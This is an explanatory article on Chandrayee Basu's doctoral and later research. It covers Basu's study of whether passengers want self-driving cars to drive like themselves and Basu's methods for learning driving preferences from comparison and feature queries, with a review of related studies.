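# Chandrayee Basu's Research on Learning How People Want Cars to Drive

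## Basu's career and the ideas behind the research

Chandrayee Basu is a computer scientist who studied how a self-driving car can learn the way its passenger wants it to drive. Basu did this work as a doctoral student at the University of California, Merced, between 2015 and 2019. Engineers who wanted to personalise a car's driving usually recorded the owner at the wheel and made the car imitate the recording. Basu had people ride in simulated cars, one of which replayed their own driving, and found that they tended to prefer a more cautious style than their own. Basu spent the rest of the doctorate on methods for the car to ask its passenger questions.

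The research matters because many AI systems learn what people want by observing what they do, which succeeds only to the extent that people's actions match what they want. Driving is a convenient way to test this because the same person can drive a stretch of road one day and ride along it as a passenger on another. Basu relates the research to value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people value. The work consists of only three conference papers and the dissertation that joins them.

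### From architecture to human-robot interaction

Basu trained first as an architect. Basu's undated CV lists a bachelor's degree in architecture from Jadavpur University in India (2001–2006), then two master's degrees in the United States, in building science at UC Berkeley and in advanced infrastructure systems at Carnegie Mellon University. Basu moved into engineering through Alice Agogino, a mechanical engineer at Berkeley. In the acknowledgements of the dissertation *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (2019), Basu thanks Agogino for offering a first project on wireless sensors and machine learning when Basu "did not know what wireless network meant".

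Basu's papers from before the doctorate are mostly about buildings. The bibliographic page *Chandrayee Basu* lists a 2013 paper on using wireless sensors to adapt a building's lighting to daylight and occupants, and a 2014 paper on forecasting solar power for a NASA building with a neural network. Two more followed in 2015, one on estimating the number of people in a room from carbon dioxide levels (a project that Basu's CV connects with a NASA internship) and the other on tracking people's movements with heat sensors.

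Basu began working on robots at Carnegie Mellon, as a research assistant in the Robotics Institute in 2014 and 2015, on a robot that locates a person by Bluetooth. Basu says Aaron Steinfeld, a researcher there, provided an introduction to human-robot interaction and the final push to apply for a doctorate in computer science. Basu's publications on cars began soon after the move to Merced, with a 2016 review of how researchers model people's trust in autonomous vehicles.

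Basu earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from UC Merced, which Basu's CV dates to 16 August 2019. Mukesh Singhal of UC Merced advised Basu and chaired the committee. Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley, who works on algorithms for human-robot interaction, sat on the committee and collaborated remotely; Basu recalls learning to discuss equations by email. The other committee members were Marcelo Kallmann, who advised on path planning, and Paul Maglio, who helped Basu get ethics approval for experiments with people. Dorsa Sadigh and Erdem Bıyık, both at Stanford, joined only for the last of the doctorate's three studies, and Bıyık contributed knowledge of mixture models (statistical models that combine several simpler ones). Basu's CV also lists two stints as a "Graduate Intern", at Berkeley's InterACT Lab in 2017 and in Stanford's computer science department in 2018.

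### After the doctorate

Basu continued working on traffic for a few months as a fellow at the training company Insight, generating abnormal vehicle trajectories from recordings of normal traffic. Basu then moved to medical language. The CV lists independent research in 2019 and 2020 on new forms of human supervision for simplifying medical texts, followed by a research post at Stanford from 2021 to 2023.

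The main product of those years is a dataset with a set of language models trained on it. Basu, Vasu and colleagues (2023), in *Med-EASi*, collected 1,979 pairs of short medical texts, one version written for experts and one for lay readers, and marked how each expert text had turned into its simple counterpart. They distinguished four kinds of edit:

- Deletion removes a word, phrase or sentence.
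- Insertion adds words that change the style or fix an error without explaining anything.
- Replacement swaps a hard term for an easier one, as when "involved" becomes "affected" in a sentence about joints.
- Elaboration keeps the content and explains it. The project's poster, by Basu and colleagues, has the example of "hypoglycemia" with "also known as low blood sugar" added after it.

Five people with medical or biomedical training annotated the harder pairs. For many of the easier pairs, lay workers chose between two machine-made annotations, or corrected them where both were wrong.

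The team then trained versions of T5-large, a general-purpose language model, to simplify texts on instruction. In the position-agnostic version, the user lists the words to replace or explain, while in the position-aware version, the user highlights them in the text. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 100 with SARI, which compares the words a system adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human simplification. On 300 test pairs, the position-aware model scored 40.2 and the position-agnostic one 39.63.

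That difference is small, and the comparison with an ordinary model is more informative. On a separate development set, a model trained without annotations scored 39.14 and the position-aware model scored 40.89. The two models trained on the annotations but given no user instructions did worse than both, at 36.47 and 37.61. So the gain seems to have come more from the user pointing at what to change than from the annotations. Three medical or biomedical experts who looked at 50 of the position-aware model's outputs were less impressed than the scores might suggest, judging that it had performed as expected 22% of the time.

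Basu and colleagues published the work in the AI for Social Impact track of the 2023 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). One co-author, Qian Yang of Cornell University, is almost certainly the same Qian Yang who co-authored the simulator study *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) while at Carnegie Mellon. The bibliographic page *Qian Yang* describes a Cornell researcher with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and a paper at the 2017 conference where the simulator study appeared.

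Basu's CV lists a postdoctoral position at Cornell from 2023. *HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 paper about a small language model that proposes medical hypotheses from chains of earlier papers, still lists Basu's affiliation as Cornell. *ReIn* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 paper about helping conversational agents recover when a user's request is ambiguous or impossible to fulfil, lists Amazon instead but gives no job title. The public record of Basu's career ends with that paper.

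### Reward functions and learning from demonstrations

To learn how someone wants a car to drive, the car's software needs a way to write the answer down. Basu's work uses a reward function, which is a score for trajectories. A trajectory is the path and speed of a car over a few seconds. The software measures several features of each trajectory, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

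R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The features are the same for everyone, but the weights, written together as w, differ from person to person, and the car has to learn them. Basu uses seven features in the dissertation's general model, including speed, distance to other cars and closeness to the centre of the lane.

Suppose a car is changing lanes while another car comes up from behind in the target lane. In trajectory A, the car speeds up and merges in front of the other car. In trajectory B, it slows down and merges behind. Both trajectories are safe. Using invented numbers, A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for distance to other cars, while B scores 0.5 and 0.8. A passenger in a hurry might give speed a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 0.2, so A's reward is 0.96 and B's is 0.66. A cautious passenger might reverse those weights, which lowers A's reward to 0.48 and raises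 B's to 0.90. The hurried passenger would therefore prefer A, and the cautious passenger would prefer B.

Few people could state such weights if asked. Inverse reinforcement learning gets around this by working backwards from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person's own driving. In its basic form, the method looks for weights under which the demonstrated driving scores at least as high, on average, as every other way the person could have driven:

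w · μ(demonstrated driving) ≥ w · μ(any other driving)

Here μ stands for the average feature values that a way of driving produces, and the dot means multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. Weights of zero always satisfy the condition, because they give all driving the same score, and many other sets of weights usually do too, so the condition alone can't identify the right ones. It is also too strict, because people do not drive perfectly by any standard. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used variant, addresses both problems by treating demonstrations as probabilistic. It assumes that the chance of a person driving a given trajectory grows exponentially with the trajectory's reward, so good trajectories are likely and slightly worse ones remain possible.

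This variant allows for random mistakes, but it does not help if people consistently and deliberately drive in a way they would dislike as passengers. If someone always follows the car in front closely, the software will infer that they like short gaps, and more recordings will only strengthen that inference.

Demonstrations can also mislead because the demonstrator lacks skill. In the thesis *Learning Preferences* (2022), Bıyık points out that people often give robots poor demonstrations because the robot is hard to control remotely or has too many joints to manage. Most adults can drive, so Basu's research faces a different problem. A person may drive competently in a demonstration and still not show how they want the car to drive.

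### Comparison queries and noisy rationality

People who cannot demonstrate what they want may still recognise it. In a comparison query, a person sees two trajectories, usually from the same starting point in the same traffic, and chooses the one they prefer. Basu took this method from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), in which Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed it for driving. They reasoned that some behaviour, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, is hard to demonstrate, and that people also struggle to rate a trajectory numerically.

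An answer to a comparison query says something about w, but people are not perfectly consistent. They misjudge, or lose attention, or find the two options nearly equal. The usual way to allow for this is to assume noisy rationality: people usually choose the option with the higher reward, and err more often when the options are close. For two trajectories A and B, the probability that a person picks A is

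P(A) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

The formula applies the exponential rule from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to a choice between two options. The idea goes back to Luce's choice axiom, a model of human choice. The rationality coefficient, β (beta), expresses how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the person answers at random, so P(A) is 50% whatever the trajectories. If A's reward is higher than B's by 1, the person picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. If the gap is only 0.1, even a person with β = 5 picks A only 62% of the time.

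The formula also determines how much the software concludes from an answer. In the lane change example, suppose the software considers the hurried and cautious weights equally likely, and the passenger picks A, the merge in front. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hurried weights rises from 50% to 59% if the software assumes β = 1, and to 88% if it assumes β = 5. Software that assumes a high β for an erratic person will therefore draw firm conclusions from answers that are partly noise.

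There are endless possible sets of weights, so the software keeps a probability for each region of them. A question wastes the passenger's time if almost any weights would lead to the same answer. Sadigh and colleagues therefore used active query selection, which chooses each question by how much its answer is expected to reveal about the weights. They treated the possible weights as a space and selected the pair of trajectories whose comparison was expected to remove the most volume from it. Their software also constructed the trajectories itself, within the limits of how a car can move. In simulated driving, this approach reached the right reward function faster than methods that lacked either active selection or constructed trajectories.

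Much of the dissertation addresses a weakness of comparisons. A demonstration shows the software a whole trajectory that the person considers good, while a comparison reveals only which of two trajectories is better. Basu notes that complicated reward functions, such as those represented by deep neural networks, can take more than a thousand comparisons to learn. That is more than any passenger will sit through. Basu proposes a middle ground called the rich query, which adds further linked questions to a comparison. One form asks which feature mattered most to the choice. Another uses several connected comparisons over the course of the drive, to allow for passengers whose preferences change with the traffic.

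Basu ties these forms together by treating every answer, whatever the question, as noisy evidence about the same hidden weights. The dissertation describes a two-player game in which the passenger and the car have the same objective, but only the passenger knows what it is. The moves in the game are the car's questions and the passenger's answers. To keep this manageable, Basu assumes that the passenger has at least a rough sense of w and answers each question on its merits, without trying to steer what the car learns. I think the first assumption is the more doubtful of the two for anyone who has never ridden in a self-driving car.

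Basu's methods are worthwhile only if people want to be driven differently from how they drive, and Basu tested that before building any of them.

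## Do people want a car that drives like them? The 2017 study

Engineers who personalise a car's driving usually assume that people want it to drive as aggressively or defensively as they do. Basu and colleagues called this the natural answer, and pointed to backseat driving as a sign that passengers want the driver to drive as they would. Inverse reinforcement learning depends on this assumption because it learns only from how a person drives.

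The assumption that people want a car that drives like them is still common. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, write that users would expect an automated car to "closely resemble their own habit", although their system also lets users adjust its aggressiveness with a slider. Most work on personalised driving can't detect that the assumption is wrong because, according to Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, it measures how well a model copies a person's manual driving, not whether the person likes the result.

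### Riding in a copy of one's own driving

Basu and colleagues recruited 15 students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24 and the other three 30 or 31. On the first visit, each student drove a simulated 9.6-mile route with 14 driving tasks, using a steering wheel and pedals on a table in front of a projection screen. On a later day the students returned as passengers. They rode through six of the original tasks, which the researchers had combined into four test tasks, and experienced each test task in four styles:

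- their own driving from the first visit, in disguise
- another participant's driving
- an aggressive style that the researchers had recorded for comparison
- a defensive style recorded for the same purpose.

After each test task, the students rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers took the style rated highest for everyday use as the preferred one, and counted each tied style separately.

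To compare how cautious the driving styles were, the researchers gave each one a defensiveness score based on features used in earlier traffic research. One feature is time headway, the distance to the car in front divided by one's own speed. A driver 30 metres behind at 15 metres per second has a headway of two seconds. Another is braking distance, which here means how far from an intersection the driver starts to brake. The researchers put each feature on a common scale across participants and reversed the sign of features such as speed, so that a higher number always meant more caution. They averaged the features to get a score for each task, then averaged the four task scores to get an overall score. Every feature counts equally, so the score does not reflect which features a passenger cares about.

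| Test task | Features in the score | Aggressive car | Defensive car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change lanes around a slowing car, then merge back | Distance and time headway, including the gap when merging back | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| 2. Change lanes while another car approaches fast, then merge back into steady traffic | Distance and time headway | −0.89 | 1.33 |
| 3. Stop at a light, then turn left | Braking distance, time to stop, three speeds | −1.82 | 0.77 |
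| 4. Turn right on green | Speed at the intersection, top speed in the turn | −1.49 | 0.72 |

Overall, 13 of the 15 students scored between the two comparison cars, so the labels "aggressive" and "defensive" were reasonable. The exception was Task 1, where several students drove more cautiously than the defensive car.

The disguise mattered because people who recognised a style as their own might favour it for that reason alone. In a pilot, one person recognised their stop at an intersection, which they attributed to braking too early with a tight brake, and said, "This looks like how I was driving." The researchers therefore adjusted the brakes and steering before the main study. For the second visit, they kept the route and traffic situations but changed the scenery and the other cars, and they shuffled the order of the tasks and styles. They also smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble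 in the expressway recordings without changing the distances between cars. They never used the phrase "driving style" with participants.

### What the passengers preferred

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Across all tasks, the preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own driving (p = .012, meaning a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time if there were no real difference). In separate tests of each task, the difference was significant only for tasks 2 and 3. On task 1, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving.

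Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. Depending on the task, 80 to 93% of students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of the preferred and perceived styles correlated at .86 (1 would be a perfect correlation). But 46 to 67% of students misidentified their own style, and the scores of their perceived and actual styles correlated at only .40.

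That conclusion is plausible, but the .86 has another possible explanation. The students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, and someone who has just enjoyed a ride may be inclined to say it resembled their own driving. The students also had some idea of how they drove. Despite considerable efforts to disguise their driving, they picked out their own style from the four 33 to 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

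### How strong the evidence is

The study's main weakness is its small sample. The researchers ran the main test on about 60 pairs of scores as though each came from a different person, but 15 students had supplied about four each. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than p = .012 suggests. By a rough calculation, a test on 15 averages would give a p-value of about .02 if each student's four answers were unrelated, and about .2, which is not statistically significant, if they were effectively identical. The true figure is probably in between.

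Six of the 15 students never preferred another style to their own. Someone choosing at random among four cars would pick their own on all four tasks about once in 256 attempts. The old assumption that people want a car that drives like them therefore seems to have worked well for a sizeable minority.

Task 1 suggests another reading of the main result, that people may want a fairly cautious car rather than one that is always more cautious than they are. Such a car would be more cautious than most of these students and less cautious than a few. Some of the students who had left more room than the defensive car still preferred the defensive car. One of them said the replay of their own driving left more room "than I would have probably".

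The students' own recordings may also have been unpleasant for reasons unrelated to aggression. Several students found the brakes or steering difficult, and the smoothing did not correct clumsy braking at intersections. A passenger who chose the defensive car on task 3 might have preferred it because its stop was better controlled.

Basu and colleagues acknowledged several limits. They had learned only which of four styles people liked best, not which style they actually wanted. They had measured style only by a defensiveness score, which left out features that some students mentioned. Their simulator also did not move, which may have distorted the sense of speed. In defence of the simulator, they reported that the most common rating of its similarity to everyday driving was +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and that only one student complained about the missing motion. They also noted that their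 result agreed with a 1999 study by Horswill and McKenna, in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control. In the dissertation, Basu calls the study a "preliminary proof of concept".

### A survey of 352 people

A larger survey also found that, on average, people want a car that drives more cautiously than they do. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. They scored each answer 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive, then averaged six questions about the person's driving and six about the car's. People's own driving averaged 0.48 and the car they wanted averaged 0.38. The gap was larger for women (0.47 against 0.34) than for men (0.50 against 0.44).

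Craig and Nojoumian's survey supports the claim that people want a more cautious car, but it fits poorly with the claim that they want a car that drives as they think they drive. Respondents could only report how they thought they drove, and they wanted a car more cautious than that. The results may differ from Basu's because these respondents were imagining a ride, while her students had just taken one.

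The one exception was people who said they trusted or somewhat trusted self-driving cars, or AI in general. Their two scores did not differ significantly. In *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, written for the university, Galoustian (2021) quoted Nojoumian as saying that this group "would want a car that matched their personal driving behavior". The result doesn't establish that, because a real difference can fail to show up in a smaller group. But if the exception is real, some of the preference for caution may come from unfamiliarity and could fade as people get used to being driven.

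### Later studies in moving simulators and real cars

The closest recent test supports Basu's result. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive a motorway route in a moving simulator and then adjust an automated car on a touchscreen until they were comfortable. The 2017 study used a static simulator and offered only four styles, so this setup removes two of its limits. With the settings people chose, the car drove more slowly, accelerated more smoothly, left larger gaps and stayed closer to the centre of the lane than they had when driving themselves. The centring is weak evidence, since software may hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the passenger wants. Speed and following distance are more convincing because participants could adjust them. But the sample was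 no larger than Basu's, and Shah and colleagues give no significance tests for the differences.

Evidence from a real road is less favourable. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive normally along a motorway near Stuttgart, then drive back the way they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), the two drives averaged 0.38 and 0.36, which is not a significant difference. The experiment cannot show whether these people wanted their own style or were unable to demonstrate the style they wanted, a problem Basu and colleagues had warned of.

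The same people then rode in a car that drove defensively, at 0.18 on the scale, with a safety driver supervising. Those whose own driving was similar rated its comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to +3, while those who drove more aggressively than the car rated it 1.83. This difference may not reflect a preference for one's own style, because the people who matched the car were all fairly cautious drivers and no aggressive driver rode in an aggressive car. When asked afterwards which style they would want, 26 of the 42 people chose the defensive car's, alone or along with others.

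Vasile and colleagues also offer an explanation for Basu's odd pair of correlations. Their participants rated their own driving as sportier when they imagined a passenger's view of it (2.90 out of 5) than from the driver's seat (2.62). If the same manoeuvre feels faster to a passenger than to a driver, people riding in a car that copies their driving exactly will find it more aggressive than their own, and a somewhat more cautious car will seem to drive like them.

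People may also want a car to match some features of their driving but not others. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, by Peng, Wei and colleagues, compared 24 people's manual driving with three automated styles on a winding road in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. People were more comfortable when the car matched their speed and the way they turned through bends, but less comfortable when it matched their lateral jerk, or how abruptly the sideways force changes. These effects were small. Similarity on all the measures together explained about 4% of the variation in comfort. The road also had no other moving traffic, so the experiment didn't test following distance, which was central to Basu's first two tasks. Vasile and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* by Peng, Merat and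 colleagues (2022), as showing that defensive and aggressive drivers alike prefer a defensive style.

An experiment with a real automated car supports Basu's finding that preferences change with the situation. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026) drove 41 people around a test track and varied how hard the car braked. The passengers generally preferred gentle or medium braking, but accepted harder braking when a pedestrian came into view unexpectedly. The experiment did not compare the car's driving with the passengers' own.

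Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, consider the question unresolved. They cite two studies in which people preferred a style like their own, and list Basu's among those in which all drivers preferred a more defensive one. "All" overstates Basu's result, because six students stayed with their own style. There is better support for the broader result that people, on average, seem to want a car that drives somewhat more cautiously than they do, though not everyone does and not in every situation.

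Schwager and colleagues avoided the dispute by learning from corrections. In a moving simulator, 43 people used a system that controlled the car's speed, and they overrode it with the pedals or the speed setting whenever they disagreed. Because drivers react late and then overreact, the software shifted each pedal correction to start earlier and averaged it with the speed the system had planned. Satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time under an override fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The method also needs someone with a foot near the pedals, which rules out a true passenger.

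A car could not have matched people's preferences on all four tasks by learning from their demonstrations and then applying a fixed correction, such as driving a little more cautiously. The gap between people's own style and their preferred style differed significantly from task to task (p = .010), and on task 1 they preferred a less cautious style than their own. Basu and colleagues proposed looking for a deviation from a person's own style that would predict how they want to be driven, but a recording of someone's driving does not show which correction they need, so the car would have to learn that from the passenger.

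## Asking people why they prefer a trajectory: the 2018 study

A comparison query has only two possible answers, so it yields at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half of the candidate reward functions. The passenger usually knows more than the answer reveals. Someone who prefers to merge behind another car could add that they cared about the larger gap and not the lower speed. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) proposed collecting this information with a feature query. After each comparison, the car asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. With seven features to choose from, the second answer can provide up to 2.8 more bits.

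Comparisons are slow, but *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons across all possible trajectories narrow down the weights further than demonstrations do, because a demonstration only shows that one trajectory is better than others from the same starting point. No passenger could answer that many queries, so how much a car learns from the first few matters more.

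### How the car learns from a reason

As with comparisons alone, the software updates the probability of each candidate set of weights by Bayes' rule after every answer. To do this, it needs the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. For the comparison, that chance comes from the noisy rationality formula. Basu and colleagues applied the same exponential rule to the feature query:

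P(feature f) = exp(β w_f |Δ_f|) / sum over all features i of exp(β w_i |Δ_i|)

Here Δ_f is the difference between the two trajectories on feature f, and β is a separate rationality coefficient for feature queries. A person is likely to name a feature if they give it a high weight and the trajectories differ a lot on it.

Suppose the software assigns equal probability to two candidate weightings of speed and distance, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Trajectory A scores 1 higher than trajectory B on both features. A's reward is higher by 1 under either candidate, so the passenger's choice doesn't change the probabilities. But if the passenger names speed as the reason, and β is 2.5, the probability of the first candidate rises from 50% to 82%.

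To learn from both answers at once, the software multiplies their probabilities:

P(choice and feature) = P(choice) × P(feature)

This treats the two answers as independent once w is known, so a person can misjudge the comparison and still name the right feature. It also allows a passenger to choose the faster trajectory and name distance as the reason, even though distance counted against that trajectory. Basu and colleagues noted that the software could instead assume people name only features that favour the trajectory they chose.

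The printed formula gives wrong results for features that people want less of. One of the study's features rises as the car gets closer to the edge of the road, so most passengers would give it a negative weight. Suppose a passenger has a weight of 0.5 for speed and −0.8 for closeness to the edge, and the two trajectories differ by 1 on both features. The edge matters more to this passenger, but the formula gives only a 4% chance that they will name it. If they name it, the software will count that as evidence that they like driving near the edge.

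When Basu and colleagues estimated β from real answers, they used a version of the formula that takes the absolute value of the weight as well, which raises the 4% to 68%. In that version, the feature answer shows how much a feature matters, and the comparison shows whether the person wants more or less of it. The dissertation repeats both formulas, so it doesn't show which one the software used.

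The software chose its questions by the volume removal method of Sadigh and colleagues. The volume that an answer removes is the average, over the candidate weights, of 1 − P(answer). Since the software does not know which answer it will get, it weights each one by its probability and picks the query with the highest expected total:

expected volume removed = 1 − sum over all answers of P(answer)²

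The score is 0.5 if the software assigns two answers equal probability, but only 0.18 if it assigns one of them a probability of 90%. The method therefore favours questions whose answers the software cannot predict.

### Tests on simulated passengers

Basu and colleagues first tested rich queries on simulated passengers, whose true weights they knew. They prepared a pool of 7,000 queries from 40 traffic situations and 19 plausible reward functions, leaving out reward functions that rewarded crashing. Each trajectory was the best possible one for some reward function, so each query compared two coherent ways of driving.

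The researchers repeated the test for 20 true reward functions, with up to 40 queries each. They measured how much probability the software gave to the true weights, how much it gave to similar weights, how closely its best guess matched the true weights, and how much reward the passenger would lose if the car drove by that guess. Rich queries beat comparisons alone on all four measures, for passengers who never made mistakes and for those who sometimes did.

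To make the noise realistic, the researchers ran a pilot with a few real people. They estimated a β of 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with feature queries. If one trajectory's reward is higher by 0.5, a person picks it 69% of the time with the first value and 94% with the second. For the feature answers, they estimated a β of 3.8 but used a more cautious 2.5.

The simulations may have swapped the comparison values. A caption in the paper, repeated in the dissertation, gives a β of 5 for comparisons alone and 2 for rich queries. If only the caption is wrong, part of the advantage of rich queries came from assuming more reliable passengers. If the caption is right, rich queries did better even though the passengers were assumed to be less reliable, which would be a stronger result. This doesn't affect the simulations with perfect passengers.

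A car cannot know in advance how well its passenger will answer feature queries, so the researchers kept the software's assumed β at 2.5 and varied the accuracy of passengers' answers from almost random to almost perfect. With almost random answers, the software did about as well as with comparisons alone, and it did better as the answers became more accurate. This is reassuring, but the comparison answers in this test were always correct, which limited the harm from bad feature answers.

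Some feature queries have no clear answer, so Basu and colleagues also let the simulated passengers say "I don't know" when all the features were about equally likely. The software then learned from the comparison alone. For one true reward function, this raised the probability on weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 queries (elsewhere the researchers give 0.9 for the same case). They then had the software predict when passengers would give this answer and choose its questions accordingly. The probability fell to 0.23, about as bad as asking no feature queries, when it should have risen further. They suspected that the predictions interacted badly with volume removal. They tested only one reward function, so it is hard to know how general the problem is.

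### Tests on ten students

Ten students, all with at least a year's driving experience, then each answered 20 comparison queries and 20 rich queries, and could skip the feature part of the rich queries. The software learned one reward function from each set. In 10 new traffic situations, the students compared the best trajectory under each reward function and chose the one from rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on whether it matched what they wanted and expected, whether they would ride in a car that drove that way, and whether it balanced safety with efficiency.

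The differences in ratings were all statistically significant (p < .01), but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The roughly 200 ratings came from only ten students, and if the software learned one student's weights badly, all of that student's ratings would be lower. The students also watched the cars from above on a screen, whereas people in the 2017 study rode in the simulated car. A manoeuvre that looks fine from above may feel different from inside.

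A rich query also contains two questions. The students gave up to 40 answers with rich queries and 20 with comparisons alone, so the study shows that a rich query teaches more than one comparison, but not that it teaches more than two. A fairer test would equalise the time or effort. In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues developed software that chooses between types of question by weighing the information expected from each against the effort it requires. They counted a comparison as half the effort of a demonstration, but did not include feature queries.

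Some evidence suggests that the extra question takes little extra effort to answer. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between mushrooms and say which features they preferred, and found no significant increase in effort over choosing alone. The students in Basu's study also found the feature queries useful, rating their usefulness at 5.8 out of 7.

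I am less convinced that feature queries make people better at comparing. The students rated this benefit at 6.3 out of 7, and it would explain the higher β in the pilot. But the software chose different pairs for the two methods. For rich queries it favoured pairs with small differences on only a few features, which Basu and colleagues acknowledged might be easier to compare. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also restricts its comparisons to pairs that differ on at most two features, speculating that these are easier to compare.

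The higher β may not mean that people gave more correct answers, because β measures accuracy relative to the gap in reward between the two trajectories. Someone who picks the better trajectory 75% of the time has a β of 1.6 if the gap is 0.69, and a β of 5.65 if the gap is 0.19. Smaller gaps could therefore have raised β with no change in accuracy. Showing people the same pairs with and without feature queries would show whether accuracy changed.

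### Choosing questions people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed a basic flaw in volume removal by proving that a question with two identical trajectories gets the top score. The passenger can only guess, so the software gives each answer a probability of one half and the question a score of 0.5, although the answer provides no information about the passenger's preferences. A question gets the same score if half of the candidate weights predict A with certainty and the other half predict B with certainty. In less extreme cases, the method picks questions that are very hard to answer. For example, if a household robot's only information is that its owner wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second, it might ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1.

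The flaw also affects rich queries, because identical trajectories make all 14 combinations of choice and feature equally likely. Basu's fixed pool of queries probably contained few identical pairs, but the flaw would still lead the software to choose pairs with small differences, as it tended to do.

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which Basu and colleagues had mentioned as an option:

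information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if w were known

The first term is high when the software cannot predict the answer, and the second is high when the person would be unsure even with settled preferences. A question comparing two identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, while the ideal question scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In the earlier example with speed and distance, the comparison scores 0 bits and the feature query about 0.3.

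Information gain learned faster than volume removal in four simulated tasks, including driving. Bıyık and colleagues then tested it with 15 people on two simulated tasks and with 12 people on a real robot task. People found its questions easier in all three tasks. They also preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulated tasks, the only ones where the researchers asked about that preference.

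Information gain has since become a standard way to choose questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use it as the baseline for a new method. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a version of it to demonstrations, choosing the conditions in which an expert's next demonstration would be most informative. In *CRED* (2026), the software also designs the environment for each comparison. Feature queries work with either way of choosing questions.

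### Learning from reasons since 2018

Researchers still ask people for reasons, but have changed what people can say. Peng and colleagues ask for a preference on each feature, such as which mushroom has the better colour. These answers give the direction of each preference, which avoids the problem with negative weights. People can also describe which features mattered, and the software treats any feature they leave out as irrelevant. It then creates extra training examples, without asking more questions, by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's choice the same. The method needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, but treating omitted features as irrelevant is risky because people may leave out a feature that matters a little.

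Basu and colleagues acknowledged that feature queries have a more serious limit, because they only work if users can understand the features. Distance to other cars is easy to explain, but a feature that a neural network learned from camera images may not be. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) presents a method that learns features from what users do while exploring a robot's abilities. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents one that learns the weights from demonstrations and lets users revise the features with corrections in ordinary language.

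In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, including Bıyık, criticise Basu's method for needing a list of features and do without one. Their system accepts a reason in free text, such as "the cube is larger", and a language model converts it into a direction in the numerical space that represents the trajectories. Training then pushes the system to attribute the choice to how the trajectories differ along that direction.

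In one test, a robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training, so choices alone could not show whether size or colour mattered. When the researchers swapped the colours, software trained without reasons judged 60% of pairs correctly, and the better version of their system judged 82% correctly. Its accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the training pairs came with reasons. But the researchers generated all the reasons automatically, and real people's reasons would be less reliable.

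Evidence from human reasons is more mixed. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, with tags such as "safe clearance" to explain each choice. Three people judged the trained robots without knowing which was which. Adding reasons raised the robot's approval from 33% to 65%. However, a simple mathematical penalty that kept the learned rewards small and smooth reached 68% without any reasons, and combining the two gave 67%. Reasons may therefore have helped mainly by steadying the training on a small dataset, as the penalty can.

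In work by Merker and colleagues, the robot gives the explanation instead of the person. It identifies which features it learned poorly from a person's demonstrations, chooses comparisons that target those features, and tells the person to focus on them. In a study with 12 people, both the targeting and the explanations improved the learned reward function, and the explanations made the queries easier to answer. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the same researchers had paired similar explanations with requests for new demonstrations, which people found more physically demanding than comparisons.

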